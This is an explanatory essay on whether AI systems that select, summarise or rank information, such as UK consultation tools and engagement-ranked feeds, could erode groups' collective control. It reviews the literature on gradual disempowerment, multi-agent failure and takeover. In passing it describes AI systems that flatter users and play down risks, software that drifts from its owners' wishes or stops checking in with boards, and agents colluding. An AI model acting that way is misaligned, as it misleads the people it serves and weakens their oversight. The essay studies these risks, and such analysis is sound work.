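# Whether machine-learning systems that mediate information could cost groups their collective control with no one in charge

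## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Voters, officials, judges, editors and managers increasingly act on information that a machine-learning system has selected, ordered, scored, summarised or drafted for them. Some researchers argue that this can shift the behaviour of whole groups toward outcomes that no participant wants, and that a group may then be unable to shift it back. The argument does not assume that a machine seizes power or that anyone plans the result. Most writing on "AI loss of control" concerns people failing to constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want to keep doing, and argues that humans can lose control of things they care about without any AI gaining control.

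In a public consultation, for example, a government asks people to comment on a proposal, and officials have to read the replies. The Independent Water Commission, a UK review of the water sector, received more than 50,000. A tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government credits the software with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which concerned cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the UK government then planned to spread the tool across departments. The Department for Transport has used a separate tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models, for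 consultations on its national transport strategy and the booking rules for driving tests, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. Geist (2026) notes in *An Illusion of Consensus* that Canada's innovation ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to process 64,600 responses about its AI strategy.

Offices in different countries, asking unrelated questions, got their first impression of public opinion from a small set of similar language models, though none of them handed a decision over to the models.

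### The intermediary and its proxy objective

An information intermediary is a system that selects, orders, scores, summarises or drafts what a decision-maker sees before deciding. A decision-maker is any person or institution that acts on the result. The operations differ in how much they hide. Selection leaves no trace of what it dropped: a search engine returns ten pages, and the reader never meets the eleventh. Ranking keeps everything available and changes what people reach first. A score compresses a case into a number, as when a statistical tool gives a judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A summary stands in for many documents, and a draft supplies wording that someone may adopt. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, for instance, has tested a system that writes first drafts of the notes explaining each clause of a bill, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments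 Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

Consult performs several of these operations in a row. DSIT's *Consult*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes the steps in a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A first prompt adds background to the consultation question. The model then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses grouped by that label, merges duplicate topics into a shorter list and rewords the list in neutral language. Finally, it assigns topics to each response. Officials can edit the output, but early mistakes carry into later steps. For example, a topic lost during merging cannot appear in the final count unless an official restores it.

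Every machine-learning system has a training objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that training raises or lowers by adjusting the system's internal numbers. Decision-makers often want things that are hard to count, such as a fair account of public opinion, news worth knowing or a sound estimate of danger. Developers therefore choose a proxy objective, something countable that usually goes along with the goal, such as clicks, rearrests or the approval of human raters. Chin and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve AI. A delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. The count matches actual deliveries until a driver has a reason to scan the code and keep the parcel.

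The gap between a proxy and "what people want" is difficult to measure because what people want is itself unclear. For Consult, DSIT wrote prompts for GPT-4o without training it further, then compared its outputs with officials' labels. In that test, a senior policy adviser's answers counted as correct. The tool matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time and two other advisers matched them 70 to 73% of the time, but those two matched each other only 62% of the time. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports a similar result from Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who used four automated methods to read 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. The usual standard in this debate is what decision-makers would want on reflection, meaning what they would endorse after seeing the underlying material and having time to weigh it.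 Anyone who claims that a proxy has diverged from that standard needs to explain how they know.

### Collective control

Chin and colleagues consider an actor in control when it can set goals and then reliably reach them. The goals must be ones that it could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway. The actor may be a person, a company, or something as loose as the field of mathematics. A group has collective control when it can set its own goals, reliably reach them and revise them.

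Chin and colleagues list four requirements. The group must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop making sense. A parliament that cannot convene lacks this ability. The group also needs a working control loop, in which it senses the state of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. Their example of poor sensing is a bus company that judges demand from the users of its timetable app, few of whom are elderly, and cuts routes accordingly. Information intermediaries mostly affect the sensing step. Recommender systems, for example, filter what a voter learns about the world before an election.

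The next requirement, which comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that the group has enough different responses. In an example from *Special Operations Forces* (2016), the environment can produce four distinct disturbances and the group has only three distinct responses, so one disturbance goes unanswered. Chin and colleagues add that capacity counts only if the group will use it. An electorate that can dismiss a government may still respond too slowly, since opinion shifts continuously and elections come every few years. Finally, pursuing the sub-goals of departments, contractors and software has to advance the goals of the whole group. This requirement is not met when pursuing a proxy objective no longer serves its original purpose.

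The definition is so broad that a person loses some control by missing a train, and a government does by losing an election, as Chin and colleagues accept. They put more emphasis on whether failures die away or grow. The claim about information intermediaries holds only if failures grow, or at least persist. A ministry that acts on a bad summary in March and corrects itself in May has kept control in any sense that matters.

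A filter on public discussion could do deeper damage than a bad summary. No parliament picks humanity's highest goals, which on Chin and colleagues' account emerge from the way billions of people argue, persuade, imitate and revise. For most of history, ideas competed through conversation, gossip, the press, trade and slow vetting by institutions. Recommender systems and generative models now filter what passes through those channels. If developers have optimised the filter for engagement rather than for truth or for what people would endorse on reflection, public discussion can produce goals that nobody selected and few would endorse. Chin and colleagues class this as a case of misaligned goals, but the filter can change which goals a group sets as well as whether it meets them. The group may then reach its new goal reliably and notice nothing wrong.

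They describe a parallel route for firms, governments and other organised groups. An organisation asks an AI system for a strategic plan, and the plan favours revenue, cost and market share because those are easy to quantify. The organisation's stated objectives then drift from its values, although no single decision is clearly wrong. Strategic goals are especially vulnerable to this drift because nobody can show that they are mistaken until long afterwards.

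The evidence for both routes is less developed than the description of them. For organisations, the main example is a business that charges $900 an hour to help companies run AI analysts. This shows that companies buy such help, but not whether any company's aims have drifted. For public discussion, Chin and colleagues argue that even a modest bias, compounded across a population over months or years, is enough to change what people want. Their argument depends on the bias accumulating, but it might instead wear off or provoke resistance.

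### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case that information intermediaries could cost a group its collective control runs as follows.

1. Decision-makers rely on mediated information and seldom look behind it. Figures on adoption are weak evidence for this. Better evidence would show decisions changing when the intermediary's output changes and the underlying facts do not.

2. The proxy objective diverges from what those decision-makers would want on reflection. Showing this takes an independent standard, such as a careful reading of the original documents or people's own later judgement of what they saw.

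3. The divergence is correlated, so that many decision-makers err on the same cases in the same direction and averaging does not remove the error. The evidence has to come from comparing errors across offices, firms or users. Accuracy figures for one office at a time cannot supply it.

4. Feedback sustains the shift. People who supply information adapt to the filter, or decisions taken on skewed information produce the data from which the next system learns. This needs observations over time, and some way to tell feedback apart from a trend that would have happened anyway.

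5. Correction fails. The group does not notice, or notices and cannot agree, or agrees and cannot act. The evidence would be attempts at reversal that did not work, or a demonstration that the means of reversal have gone.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people showing that the early steps hold and then claiming the last one. If only the first holds, a group depends on its tools, as it depends on electricity, and may be better off for it. If the second also holds, some decisions get worse, but this is an ordinary product fault, and the effects may cancel out across many offices. At the third step, a collective outcome changes, and at the fourth, the change lasts. Only at the fifth has the group lost collective control. None of the five steps shows that nobody intended the outcome, so that needs a separate test.

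The whole claim is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole would have about a 33% chance. The 80% is invented, and the steps can also make one another more likely. For example, when every office uses similar tools, there is no unaffected office to compare with, which makes correction harder.

The published evidence suggests that the consultation tools meet the first step at least in part, and the second less clearly. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that in the Scottish trial, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and that the differences between their themes and the tool's had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. Scattered errors produce this pattern, but the third step requires the opposite kind of error. The Department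 for Transport's tool gives more cause for concern. Computer Weekly reports that an Alan Turing Institute evaluation found it systematically less accurate at matching responses to themes for certain demographic groups. Officials review the list of themes, but language models assign responses to those themes by majority vote, so officials could miss an error that always affects the same people.

Feedback is so far a risk that has been warned about. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that the harder problem may be people gaming the process, and that an AI tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. Correction is still possible in the British cases, since officials can edit what Consult produces and the Water Commission's staff also read stakeholders' responses by hand.

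### Whether anyone is in charge

A controlling agent is an actor that intends the collective outcome and could produce or reverse it alone. Applying the test means naming the outcome and checking each candidate, such as the company that trained the model, the office that configured it, the minister who reads the summary, and the people who sent in responses. If any of them meets both conditions, the case is manipulation or ordinary politics. If each lacks either the intention or the power, there is no controlling agent.

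The Canadian consultation shows why the test matters. The ministry used AI to summarise 32 papers from its expert committee and the public's replies. Geist, a critic of the result, argues that it turned blunt advice about Canada's slowness and shortage of capital into balanced language with few trade-offs. A language model might well smooth over disagreement without anyone asking it to, but Geist suspects that the government did not want to pass on the alarm. If he is right, ministers or their staff are the controlling agent and the software was their instrument. His comparison cannot settle which explanation is correct, partly because he made his own summaries with ChatGPT and Perplexity. He could make the comparison only because the ministry had published the expert papers. The ministry had not published the survey responses, and BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and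 public consultation* adds that the ministry did not disclose its prompts or how it judged that the software had classified at least 90% of responses successfully.

The owner of an intermediary is not always in charge of it. A publisher who orders the ranking tilted toward one candidate has ownership, intention and power together, but an owner can lack the intention or the power. OpenAI owns GPT-4o, yet DSIT states that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can see the consultation data that Consult processes, so OpenAI can hardly intend a consultation's result. It could withdraw the model from everyone, but that is far too blunt a way to correct one skewed summary. The department owns the pipeline and can change the output, but it cannot fully explain how the model reaches its conclusions, which DSIT lists among the risks.

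Social media companies are a harder case. A company that ranks posts by engagement intends to increase engagement. It may foresee that divisive material will become more prominent without wanting this to happen. Critics can reasonably hold the company responsible for a harm it foresaw. The test allows this, because an owner can be to blame for an outcome without being its controlling agent.

The larger claim is weaker where an owner did not intend the outcome but could undo it and has no wish to. The group then has somebody to regulate, and the fifth step is far from proven. The claim is strongest where even a willing owner could not restore the earlier state alone, because rivals would take its users or because suppliers and audiences have already adapted. The essayist Scott Alexander calls this kind of competition "Moloch". It also figures in the "gradual disempowerment" hypothesis, that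 people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their part in the economy, culture and the state.

### Whether groups ever had control, and what editors always did

One objection is that groups cannot lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for this argument about AI in general, and Watson and Brezovec (2025) for a deeper version drawn from social systems theory. In that version, political systems reproduce themselves by their own internal logic. Outsiders can disturb such a system but never command it, and they should work with its existing tendencies. Chin and colleagues reply that working with those tendencies is a form of control. Someone who observes how a system behaves and shapes its conditions to reliably get the intended result has control, though it is imperfect. Their example at the scale of humanity is the ozone layer, which began to recover after people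 detected its thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and put the ban into effect.

The ozone case refutes the strong form of the objection, that large groups never steer, because one success is enough to disprove it. It is weaker evidence of how often they do. Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly and trace its thinning to one family of chemicals, and few questions before a parliament are that easy to settle. The objection still shows that a claim of loss needs a baseline, which is how well the electorate, profession or agency detected and corrected its mistakes before the intermediary arrived. A group that took ten years to notice an error then, and still takes ten years now, has not lost control.

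The other long-standing objection is that people have always acted on filtered information. Editors chose the news, clerks summarised the files, and contractors read the consultation replies. This is a good objection, and the British figures support it. The government reports that on the water review, Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. A fairer one uses the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the assigned labels were right with how many of the right labels were found. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. In DSIT's earlier test, officials also made procedural errors, such as missing a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29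 of 1,200 cases. These figures are evidence against a complaint that machines read worse than civil servants.

The argument has to rest on something other than accuracy, most likely the uniformity that a shared tool brings. DSIT says that before Consult, departments had no standard process for analysing consultation responses. Teams read the responses, sorted them into themes and counted them by hand, or paid a contractor to do it. This was slow and inconsistent, but different teams were unlikely to have the same blind spots. Standardisation is a benefit of the tool, as DSIT says, but it could also let a small error repeat across around 500 consultations a year.

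Speed may also distinguish machine filters from human ones. Chin and colleagues suggest that because human institutions were slow, people had time to see whether a new goal was doing them any good. An intermediary that shortens months of reading to two hours removes some of that time, and if departments then stop employing people who know how to do the reading, they also lose the means of checking. For the claim to describe something new, the machine filter must be more uniform across decision-makers than the human filters were, work faster than anyone can check, or leave fewer people able to do without it. A ministry that used several dissimilar tools, published the original responses and kept staff who still read a sample of them would process responses faster and keep about as much control as before.

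## Moloch and multi-agent accounts of harm that nobody intends

A group can arrive at an outcome that all its members dislike even when each of them understands the situation and chooses sensibly. Scott Alexander collected fourteen examples in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), including arms races, polluted lakes and scientific journals that keep publishing surprising but unreliable results. Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed their children. The essay's title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander finds the image useful because picturing the system as a person makes it clear that no such person exists.

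In his examples, people compete for something, such as profit or votes, and one of them discovers that giving up something else they all value brings an advantage. The others copy this or lose. Once everyone has copied it, nobody is ahead any more and what they valued is gone.

### Two news outlets

Suppose two news outlets compete for the same readers, and each can report soberly or sensationally. The table shows what each earns, in invented units of readership and income, with outlet A's figure first.

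| | B is sober | B is sensational |
|---|---|---|
| **A is sober** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A is sensational** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If outlet B keeps its reporting sober, outlet A earns 5 by doing the same and 7 by turning sensational, because it takes readers from B. If B turns sensational, A earns 2 by staying sober and 3 by joining in. A therefore earns more by turning sensational whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both turn sensational and earn 3 each, though they could have earned 5 each by staying sober. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither outlet gains by going back to sober reporting alone, because its earnings would drop from 3 to 2.

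This is a coordination failure only because the outlets themselves lose. If sensational news earned each of them 6, only their readers would be worse off. That would be an ordinary conflict between sellers and customers, and helping the outlets cooperate would not help their readers. Anyone who blames Moloch for bad news coverage therefore has to show that the outlets would rather not produce it.

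Traps also differ in how hard they are to undo. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where citizens must kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. People obey only because they expect everyone else to. If everyone expected the rule to lapse, it would, and nobody would have a reason to revive it, so a believable public announcement might free the country. An agreement between the two outlets would be more fragile because each would still gain by breaking it, so they would need some way to punish cheating.

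Outlets that compete repeatedly can punish each other for cheating. Suppose each outlet stays sober until the other turns sensational, and then turns sensational for good. Cheating earns 7 once and 3 in every later round, while staying sober earns 5 every round. If an outlet values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, staying sober is at least as good as cheating when 5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Two outlets that watch each other and care enough about later rounds could therefore both stay sober. Thousands of publishers would find this much harder, since they could easily miss a lapse and would all lose by punishing it.

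Goodwill is another way out. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, calls Alexander too pessimistic and suggests that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Whether a little niceness is enough depends on how much an outlet gains by switching. Suppose each outlet counts its rival's earnings at a fraction *w* of its own. If the rival stays sober, staying sober is worth 5 + 5*w* and switching is worth 7 + 2*w*, so an outlet stays sober only if *w* is at least two-thirds. If switching earned 5.1 instead of 7, a *w* of about 3% would be enough.

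### Who sets the payoffs

When most readers arrive through a feed or a search engine, the intermediary's rule for allocating attention largely determines how much outlets gain from sensationalism. Suppose the intermediary changes its rule so that a sensational outlet loses *t* points. If *t* is above 2, sober reporting scores higher whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. If *t* is between 1 and 2, each outlet does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the likely result is one sober outlet and one sensational one. If *t* is below 1, sensationalism still scores higher whatever the rival does.

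The company that runs the intermediary could therefore end the trap without either outlet's agreement, so the Moloch account is weaker where one intermediary dominates. If several intermediaries compete and the first to demote sensational stories would lose users to the rest, the companies face the same trap as the outlets. Whether users would leave is an empirical question.

Alexander applied his idea to the news in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). He argues that outlets and activists gain attention from controversy, so divisive cases crowd out those people agree on. American media spent months on the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson but had largely ignored the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had choked a month earlier. In a Pew poll, 73% of white people with an opinion sided with the officer in Brown's case, while 63% sided with Garner in his. Alexander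 thinks Brown's case spread because people disagreed about it. He wishes there had been a conspiracy of liberal journalists, since they could have picked the clearer case.

He also blames the design of platforms. On Tumblr, a user who wanted to answer a post had to repost all of it to their own followers, so rebutting an insult also spread it to new readers. He says that on his own blog a post on charity gets about 2,000 readers and the most divisive posts get 16,000, although he considers charity his most important topic.

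These examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is. Alexander chose the two police cases after seeing what happened to them, and they differed in other ways besides how much they divided people. Some evidence suggests that the coverage left the campaigners worse off, as a coordination failure requires. White Americans' confidence that their local police treated races equally rose from 35% to 52% after the Ferguson story broke. Alexander concedes that the question's wording could explain this, because people may have compared their own police favourably with Ferguson's. Batu El and James Zou later used the name Moloch in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which deals with language models that compete for audiences.

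Alexander also asks why competition hasn't already ruined everything. He points to spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can do, and enforced agreements. He adds that competition often rewards what people value. A coffee grower, for example, has to please coffee drinkers. This last protection fails when customers can't see what they are getting. A pesticide that raises yields but makes drinkers ill will spread until somebody finds out. News readers are in a similar position because they have to click on a story before they can judge whether it was worth reading.

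### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

In Alexander's examples, no single competitor can stop the process. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, adds that replacing the competitors may not stop it either. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that keep going whichever agents perform the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group carries on and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front can change, which makes the process agent-agnostic. Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member.

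His main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Competing technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. The software can do most of the managers' work, and companies that don't hand decisions over to it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin trading mainly with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators can't show that consumers have suffered. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and production gradually uses up the land, water and air that humans need.

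Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version companies automate engineering before management, and in another banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure acts as a control loop, removing slow producers and keeping fast ones whatever order the changes come in. He concludes that making each AI system safe would help but wouldn't be enough, and that people also need to reduce the pressure or change the rules for how companies deal with one another. He doesn't regard all such processes as bad, and would endorse one in which private regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

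The retellings illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Critch wrote all the endings. One reader who admired the post objected that it assumes the economy nearly always adopts the most efficient option. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt.

### The dispute with Christiano and Kosoy

Two other AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, challenged the story in the comments beneath it. Both thought it described a familiar problem, in which AI systems fail to do what their own users want. Christiano asked why a company would maximise production while its shareholders got nothing, if its software served those shareholders. He argued that a loyal automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board and look for a way out. Kosoy accepted that systems serving different people could get stuck in a bad outcome, but she thought people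 with loyal AI systems could ask them to design better ways of cooperating.

Christiano also doubted that competition puts human values at enough of a disadvantage to eliminate them. He estimated that if the average investor saved 99% of income, someone who saved 95% and spent the rest on living well would see their share of the economy fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. On the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. People could live comfortably on much less than 5% of such an economy.

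Critch replied that the story is about a failure to bargain. Each automated chief executive at first checks in regularly with its board, but this slows the company down. The board then tells the software to act without checking in, even though the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make it harder to reach one. Critch also treats alignment, meaning how closely a system does what people want, as a matter of degree. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 multiplied by itself is always 1.

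Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought it was a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision but drifts away from what the owner really wants. Critch's arithmetic also assumes that small errors multiply. If boards notice and correct some of them, the product needn't shrink towards zero.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, argued that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and would do so if trustworthy AI advisers told them they were about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century through a race in which two or more cultures loosen their control over their technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single agent at about 3% at most.

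Christiano and Kosoy show that competition alone doesn't explain the ending. Critch has to say where the benefits go, and his answer requires systems that drift from their owners' wishes, at least a little at a time. But Critch shows that loyalty to an owner isn't enough when the owners themselves are trapped. The two news outlets would be trapped even without misaligned AI, because software that wrote exactly the headlines each editor wanted, given what the rival was doing, would still leave both outlets with 3.

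Kosoy's remedy applies to the outlets too, since good advisers could help them agree on sober reporting. Shulman's argument applies less well because it relies on leaders who fear imminent death, and a slow decline in the quality of public information gives nobody such an urgent reason to act.

### Related accounts

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already argued, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), that sorting harms into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. They use the term "structural risk" for danger that comes from surrounding conditions, such as rivalry between states, which make that last step more likely or more destructive. Critch gives an example in which two countries build systems that detect an attack and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One detector malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. A better detector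 would have helped, but so would a less hostile relationship between the countries. In Critch's second version, people decide whether to retaliate, with public instructions to strike if the detector reports an attack, and the war still happens. This version is more troubling for anyone who relies on an information intermediary, because the people making the final decision know only what the machine reports.

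In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classify harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. Their category for diffuse responsibility covers harm from technology with so many creators and users that no one is uniquely accountable. In one of their stories, a tool uses public information to predict whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them turn to crime. No employer intended this. The classification helps in deciding whom to hold to account, but it doesn't measure how likely the harms are.

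*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the incentives of the AI agents involved. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way, as when two cars swerve to the same side. Conflict happens when agents have different aims and end up worse off, as the news outlets do. Collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

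The last category is a warning about Critch's remedy. Publishers who could agree to avoid sensationalism could also agree to bury a story. The authors list seven factors that raise the risk:

- information that some agents have and others lack
- networks that spread errors
- selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour
- feedback that makes a system unstable
- difficulty in making believable commitments
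- abilities or goals that emerge only in a group of agents
- security weaknesses that arise when agents interact

In one small experiment, a language model rewrote news articles several times in different styles, and the versions became less and less reliable for answering factual questions about the originals. This is direct evidence that errors can build up when one machine's output becomes the next one's input, though it does not show how often newsrooms work that way.

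The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with how a catastrophe unfolds. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative catastrophe, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption each do limited damage. Together they wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. Her account depends on the harms reinforcing one another faster than institutions repair them. She supports this with a scenario and an argument from systems theory, but no measurements.

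### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest account of a loss of control without a takeover is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people as well as they have partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people believed them and passed them on. An institution that treated people badly enough damaged itself. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, the institutions keep their formal duties to people but lose this practical reason to fulfil them.

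States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their rulers depend less on taxing a productive population, and many have felt less need to give citizens a say. This supports the argument about the state, but oil states vary a great deal. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a process of evolution in which beliefs, customs and art vary, spread and die out. Until now, every stage of this process has needed human minds. A belief that ruined or killed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful most of culture could become. AI systems can now write and illustrate material, choose who sees it, and converse with people as companions. Ideas could then spread because they suit these systems and the companies that run them, even if they don't benefit people, and new variants could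 appear faster than people learn to resist them. Harmful ideas spread well before computers, so the claim is that AI would weaken an existing limit.

The three systems also affect one another. People have used the vote to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one system makes it harder for people to defend their influence in the others. Politicians might still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

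Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks the point about cultural evolution is good but disagrees with much of the rest. He argues that people who lose their wages can still own the companies and machines, so income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He expects a few people to become extremely powerful, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from all humans losing power.

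On culture, he replies that people with money would still decide what to buy. People exploited by addictive products would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. On the state, he asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could all lose power without noticing if they had truthful AI advisers. He guesses that everyone losing power despite reliable alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

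Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of firms selling products built on their models. In this scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so firms sell those. The few people who use franker assistants issue warnings, which the others take as attacks on their status. Leaders grow used to ideas that justify what they are already doing. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a major source of risk. Information matters most in this version, because the group fails to act on a danger that its advisers could have described accurately.

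In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit answers this kind of objection by complaining that people tend to move the problem out of sight. They say that the state will keep the economy serving people, and that voters or owners of wealth will keep the state serving people. The criticism fits Davidson's defence of culture, which depends on people remaining rich, and therefore on governments continuing to respect and enforce their property. It doesn't refute him, because institutions that support one another can be stable and often have been. Relying on people to copy successful lives has a separate weakness, because people increasingly learn who is flourishing from the same feeds and assistants that may be exploiting them.

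### Information without the replacement of labour

Much of this literature depends on AI taking over human work. The Production Web scenario requires software that can run companies and robots that can build factories. The economic argument for gradual disempowerment requires machines that replace most workers, as does the prediction that states will stop depending on their citizens. Davidson's remarks about capital and taxation also concern that future, so they do little to answer a claim about how voters learn the news today.

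The claims about information don't depend on machines replacing workers. Publishers can chase a ranking rule, employers can trust a misleading score, and officials can act on a poor summary while everyone keeps their job. Researchers can test these claims now. However, the strongest reason to think a loss of control would be permanent is the argument that people lose leverage when their labour is no longer needed. Workers who can strike and citizens whose taxes the government needs still have leverage, however distorted their information is. Anyone who thinks information intermediaries alone could make a group lose control therefore has to explain why people wouldn't use that leverage. They might not notice the problem, or they might disagree about it because their information differs, but either explanation needs its own evidence.

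The evidence so far is thin. Critch and Kasirzadeh offer scenarios, as do Critch and Russell in their stories about diffuse responsibility. Kulveit and colleagues add historical comparisons, which apply mainly to states and economies. The evidence about information consists of Alexander's selected news stories and blog figures, and the rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues. The reasoning in the two-outlet game holds for any payoffs ordered as in the table, but finding out whether real publishers face such payoffs, and whether a ranking system produces them, requires observation.

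## How ranking by engagement changes what people see and think

Researchers have tested social media feeds more thoroughly than any other information intermediary. They can show one person two orderings of the same material, or randomly assign thousands of people to different feeds and question them weeks later. The results bear mainly on two early steps of the argument, whether people's judgements depend on what the intermediary shows them and whether its proxy objective departs from what they want. A few results also give some idea of whether a change lasts.

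### How a feed ranker works

When a user opens an app, the software first gathers posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts new to them. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and sorts the posts by their totals.

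Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34. Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The posts would tie if a reply had a weight of 3, and any higher weight would put B ahead. The score is the same whether the expected reply thanks the author or calls the author a liar.

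The weights are a business decision that someone at the company can change. The probabilities come from users, so which posts rise also depends on who reacts and to what.

### Who does the engaging

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model this second influence mathematically. In the model, people want to know the answer to a question, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person starts with a private estimate, and each news item also contains an estimate. Both kinds of estimate follow bell curves centred on the truth. Before clicking, a person can see only an item's position in the ranking and which side it takes. Most people prefer items that take their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

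After clicking, a person may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its estimate is within half a standard deviation of their own. (A standard deviation measures how widely a set of values is spread.) The model's crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In its simplest version, the probability that someone is the sort of person who highlights at all is

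p = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations between that person's estimate and the centre. This gives zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, a highlight adds a further η, and the platform ranks items by popularity. In the long run, the clicks that go to items at position *y* are roughly proportional to

(1 + η · μ(y)) · f(y)

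where *f(y)* is how common such items are and *μ(y)* is how many highlights they attract from the people who click on them. If η is zero, clicks simply follow the supply of items and cluster around the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow highlights, which peak on either side of the truth and dip in the middle. Extreme items move up the ranking, moderates click on them because they are near the top, and those clicks push them up further. When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between what people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8.

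Nobody in the model wants to mislead anyone. Total engagement also rises with η, so a company paid for engagement has a reason to set it high. Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a lower η more profitable.

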